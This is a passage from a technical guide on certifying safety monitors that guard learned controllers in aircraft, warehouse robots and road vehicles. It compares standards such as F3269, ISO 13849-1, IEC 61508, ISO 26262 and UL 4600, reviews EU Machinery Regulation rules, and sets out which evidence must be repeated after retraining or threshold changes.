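Europe and the United States also differ in how they treat the network itself. According to *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), EASA writes general guidance first, whereas the FAA learns from individual applications. In one of these, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function has a low assurance level, D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and the company agreed on the necessary evidence in an "issue paper", and the network's requirements were not reduced for its being only one part of a larger program.

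EASA takes the same view of learned parts within a larger system, and at first it will not accept any at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that such a part needs the full rigour of its assigned level, but this leaves open which level the safety assessment assigns when a monitor is present. Under the system-level standard ARP4754A, one of two independent parts can carry level A while the other drops to C, but no lower. Under F3269, the controller can have no level. The team should therefore settle the network's level with the authority before collecting training data, because a level C network needs records that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

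The proposed joint standard for learned parts, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an earlier set of slides, gave June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to be addressed. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to level C. It treats the model and its data processing as one unit for assurance.

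These limits exclude controllers trained by reinforcement learning from the first issue. EUROCAE plans a June 2027 analysis of what such controllers would need. The limits also exclude learned monitors for the most critical functions, those of level A or B, because F3269 requires a monitor to have the same level as the function it guards and the draft stops at level C. Under these documents together, only conventional monitors can guard those functions.

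EASA's rules are at a similar stage. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency's first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and reinforcement learning will come later. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to the comments on that proposal, and that a second proposal was to apply the first to each area of aviation.

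A drone that a network flies without a pilot falls under EASA's Level 3, "advanced automation", in which people have little or no chance to intervene in real time. The latest draft of the agency's concept paper, which EASA opened for a ten-week consultation, explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is guidance and not a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) includes runtime assurance in its assessment and still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

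### Industrial and mobile robots

The warehouse robot's makers can buy a laser scanner and a safety controller that are already certified. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety functions in machine controls, rates each function from a to e, mainly by how often its equipment fails dangerously. Level d covers rates of 1 to 10 dangerous failures per ten million hours. Suppose the scanner contributes 0.8 failures to that rate, the controller 0.2 and the brakes 2. The total of 3 falls within level d, which ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people in front of driverless trucks.

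This rating doesn't show whether 2.48 metres is far enough. It also doesn't give an accident rate, because a broken scanner hurts somebody only if the network creates a demand before anyone notices the fault. If the network creates one demand in 1,000 hours and a daily check reliably finds faults, at most about 2 per cent of such failures would cause an accident. If it creates one demand in 100 hours, that maximum rises to about 21 per cent, although the scanner's certificate is the same.

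ISO 10218:2025 follows the same division for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers its application, whose risks the integrator must assess. A certified arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a knife, so the 2025 edition refers to a "collaborative application" rather than a "collaborative robot".

The monitor's required level can depend on the network without anyone intending it. An annex to ISO 13849-1 lets a designer lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is improbable. If the warehouse team argues that its network hardly ever drives at people, and so builds a level c monitor instead of level d, the monitor's approval depends on that network. The next network may drive at people more often, and the level c monitor would then be inadequate even with the correct threshold.

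IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, limits this kind of credit. The team can leave the ordinary control system out of the safety-related part if the two are separate, but it may then claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for the control system, however well the network does in tests. The warehouse owner accepts one serious injury per ten million hours, so the monitor has to prevent the accident in at least 99 of every 100 dangerous failures.

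The standard also distinguishes safety functions needed at most once a year from those needed more often. The relevant figure is the probability of failure when needed for the first kind and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for the second. If a new network needs the safety function once in 1,000 hours, that is about nine times a year for a robot that drives day and night. If the earlier network needed it once every two years, the supplier may have provided a probability of failure when needed, but the new network requires an hourly rate.

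In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI used in or alongside safety functions. Its categories include AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. This category covers a learned controller that changes how often the monitor has to act. A technical report contains no requirements to certify against. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469.

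### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part, called a safety element out of context, without knowing which car it will go in. The supplier of an emergency-braking monitor would have to write down its assumptions about the brakes, the sensor's position and the top speed, and the car maker then checks whether they hold. This resembles the warehouse monitor's contract and has the same weakness. If the supplier set the threshold using recordings of one learned driver and doesn't list that driver's behaviour as an assumption, the car maker won't know to check it.

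ISO 26262 also allows designers to split an integrity requirement between independent elements. Integrity levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. In one permitted split, the monitor must meet level D and the controller needs only ordinary quality management. Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and an analysis must show that a single cause won't make both fail.

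The warehouse monitor with the 2-metre threshold would fail the first condition, because it protects people only if the network slows down. The monitor in the CARLA driving study missed too many crashes to meet that condition either. A camera shared by the controller and the monitor could fail the second condition.

The standard covers malfunctions, so it doesn't apply to a scanner that works as designed but can't detect someone in dark clothing. ISO 21448 covers such limits in equipment that is working correctly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

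UL 4600, a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle, has no numerical pass mark. Assessors judge whether the argument for the whole vehicle is complete and well supported, so a monitor threshold tuned to the network is acceptable in principle if the argument includes this dependence and the evidence comes from that monitor and network together. The standard also requires indicators that show during operation whether the argument still holds. For the warehouse, one indicator could be the share of encounters in which the robot is moving faster than 1 metre per second when a person crosses the threshold. If that share rises after an update, any claim that relied on careful driving needs review.

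### EU law on machines that learn

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to robots sold in Europe. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, at least if they follow the relevant standards. An outside body must always assess safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This requirement also applies when such systems are built into a machine, but it covers only those systems, not the whole machine.

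The laser scanner and its short program don't learn, so they aren't in this category. Neither is the learned controller, as long as the monitor alone protects people. If the team shortens the threshold because the network slows the robot near people, the network arguably performs part of a safety function, and the robot might then need outside assessment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the team trained beforehand and then froze. The team should ask a notified body, which carries out these assessments.

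The regulation also comes closer than most standards to a rule on thresholds. The manufacturer's risk assessment must establish the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. If people's safety depended on a detector that keeps resetting its own threshold from recent runs, that detector would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The rule doesn't prevent the manufacturer from choosing a poor limit.

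The EU's AI Act adds duties for some AI used as a safety component in products that need outside assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to December 2027 for other high-risk AI. A robot maker therefore has to deal with the Machinery Regulation first.

### Which schemes cover a tuned pair

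| Scheme | Can be assessed separately | Needs the whole machine | What bears on a threshold tuned to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3269 | Development of the monitor, switch and fallback | Bounds, threshold and protected operating range | The threshold must come from safe limits, but no rule covers tuning |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | The learned model with its data processing, up to level C | The system's safety assessment | A conventional monitor lies outside the learned unit |
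| ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 | Scanner, safety controller and brakes | Risk assessment of the application | No specific rule; the risk assessment has to reveal it |
| IEC 61508 | Components with a safety manual | Hazard and risk analysis | A limit on the credit for the controller, and an impact analysis for every change |
| ISO 26262 | An element with stated assumptions | The vehicle's safety goals | Each element must meet the requirement alone if the team splits it |
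| UL 4600 | Evidence about individual elements | The safety case | The argument must include the dependence |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety components | The machine's risk assessment | Limits on later changes to safety settings |

None of these schemes contains a specific test for tuning, but an assessor can largely make up for this by asking where each number in the threshold came from. The numbers behind 2.48 metres come from brake tests, the scanner's data sheet, the speed limiter and a standard walking speed. If any number came from recordings of the network, the approval covers only that network.

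### What a change reopens

Under every scheme, someone has to decide which evidence is still valid after a change. In the following table, a looser threshold makes the robot brake later and a stricter one earlier. The table assumes the original threshold did not depend on the network.

| Change | Evidence that stands | Evidence to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Threshold calculation, bench tests of the monitor, braking tests, component certificates | Demand rate for each type with the monitor off, rate of stops, behaviour when an assumption fails, calibration of any failure detector | The new network creates different demands, so an average coverage figure doesn't carry over |
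| Looser threshold | Braking and scanner tests, demand rate with the monitor off | Calculation of the distance, bench tests around the new value, coverage and stops of the pair | The fallback has less room, and the old proof covers only the old distance |
| Stricter threshold | Proof that the distance is sufficient, braking tests, demand rate with the monitor off | Return conditions, rate and location of stops, accidents caused by stopping, tests of the pair | Interventions happen in more places and in new situations |
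| New sensor | Braking and switch tests, site rules | Detection, error and delay, then the threshold and every test that used the old signal | The monitor's guarantee starts with what the sensor detects |
| New operating area | Bench tests and component certificates | Every contract assumption about the site, the protected operating range, demands of each type | People, floors, corners and lighting may differ |
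| Retrained monitor | Switch and braking tests, demand rate with the monitor off | Calibration, coverage for each type of demand, false alarms, timing, tests of the pair | Its old detections are evidence about a different monitor |

The demand rate measured with the monitor off remains valid when only the threshold changes, because the network is the same. If the team also retrains the network alongside the new threshold, it has made two changes and has to gather the evidence in both rows again.

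A looser threshold can be sound if something other than the network compensates. With the figures used for the warehouse robot, the team could reduce the threshold from 2.48 to 2.2 metres if the motor drive limits the speed to 1.33 metres per second. A slower sensor can require a higher threshold. If a new scanner scans every 0.08 seconds instead of every 0.04, and the monitor still tolerates one missing scan, the reaction time increases by 0.08 seconds and the threshold has to rise from 2.48 to 2.73 metres.

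Moving the same network to a faster computer doesn't alter its weights, but it may change rounding and timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis when the computer that runs the network changes, and that the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically.

### Why braking earlier can be more dangerous

Suppose somebody complains that the robot comes too close, and the team raises the threshold from 2.48 to 4 metres. The proof for people walking in an open aisle still holds, since any distance above 2.48 metres is enough. But under the interface document, the network regains control when everybody is at least 3.2 metres away, which is now below the threshold. If a person stood between 3.2 and 4 metres away, the robot would start, brake at once and start again two seconds later, and it might repeat this until the person left.

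The network may also be unsuited to the new monitor. If it learned to steer around people at about 3 metres while training with the old monitor, the new one will stop the robot before it begins to turn. The robot may then stand in the middle of a forklift lane. With the old monitor, it would have driven past the person.

Even rare harm from stopping can matter if the robot stops often enough. Suppose one stop in a million injures somebody, for example because a forklift hits the robot and its load falls. If the robot stops once every 100 hours, that is one injury per 100 million hours. If the stricter threshold makes it stop every five hours, the rate rises to one injury per five million hours. That is twice the rate the owner accepts, not counting the accidents that the monitor fails to prevent.

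A stricter threshold is safer if three things are true: the fallback is harmless wherever the robot might use it, the rest of the system doesn't depend on the old value, and people won't switch the monitor off because it annoys them. The fallback is plausibly harmless in an empty aisle, but tests have to establish that for lanes, ramps and doorways. More can go wrong with a filter that steers as well as brakes. For example, a larger error allowance caused the vehicle with the reversed motion model to drive over the edge.

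### Modular safety cases

A modular safety case makes it easier to find what a change reopens. The team divides the argument into modules and lists each module's claims, its evidence and what it relies on from other modules. The warehouse robot could have modules for the scanner, the monitor's program, the brakes, the site, the network and the finished robot. The monitor's module relies on the scanner's error limit, the braking rate and the site's rule against running, but not on anything from the network module.

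When the team retrains the network, it follows the references from the network's module to the module for the finished robot, which uses the demand rate and the rate of stops. The team doesn't reopen the monitor's module. If someone had justified a 2-metre threshold by the way the network drives, the monitor's module would have to refer to the network's, and the assessor would see at once that the two can't be approved separately.

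The method works only if the references are complete. For example, the network's driving style affects brake wear, so the brake module depends on the network unless the brakes are inspected often enough for any driving style. Omitting such a reference is worse than having no modules, because the team then has a documented reason not to look for the dependence. During each review, someone who didn't write the modules should look for missing references.

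### Change plans agreed in advance

If every retraining needs a new negotiation, the team will retrain rarely and miss useful improvements. The team can agree with the assessor beforehand which changes are allowed and which tests they must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already approves such plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. It can then make changes that follow the approved plan without a new application.

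EU law also makes exceptions for planned changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk that calls for further protective measures. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment. Planned updates can still be unsafe, so the tests in the plan have to be strict enough to catch those that are.

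For the warehouse network, the plan could contain these conditions:

1. The team may retrain the network on new recordings from the same warehouse. The network's inputs, its command limits, the monitor and the fallback stay as they are.
2. With the monitor off, the new version may cause at most 12 collisions in fresh scenes that represent 20,000 hours of work.
3. The demand rate for each type, and the share of collisions when an assumption fails, must stay below limits that the assessor has approved.
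4. The team may submit two versions a month to this test, and has to log every attempt.
5. A version that passes drives one robot for two weeks before the others receive it, and the previous version stays available.
6. Any change to the threshold, the scanner or the site goes back to the assessor.

The second condition allows at most 12 collisions, even though one demand in 1,000 hours would amount to 20, because a network whose true rate is above the limit could easily produce a count of 20. With 12 or fewer, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit. A network that would cause eight collisions on average passes about 94 per cent of the time, so the test rarely blocks good versions.

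The fourth condition exists because repeated attempts weaken that confidence. A network exactly at the limit passes about 4 per cent of the time. If the team tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. The assessor should therefore see the failures in the log as well as the success, and lower the limit of 12 if the team needs more attempts.
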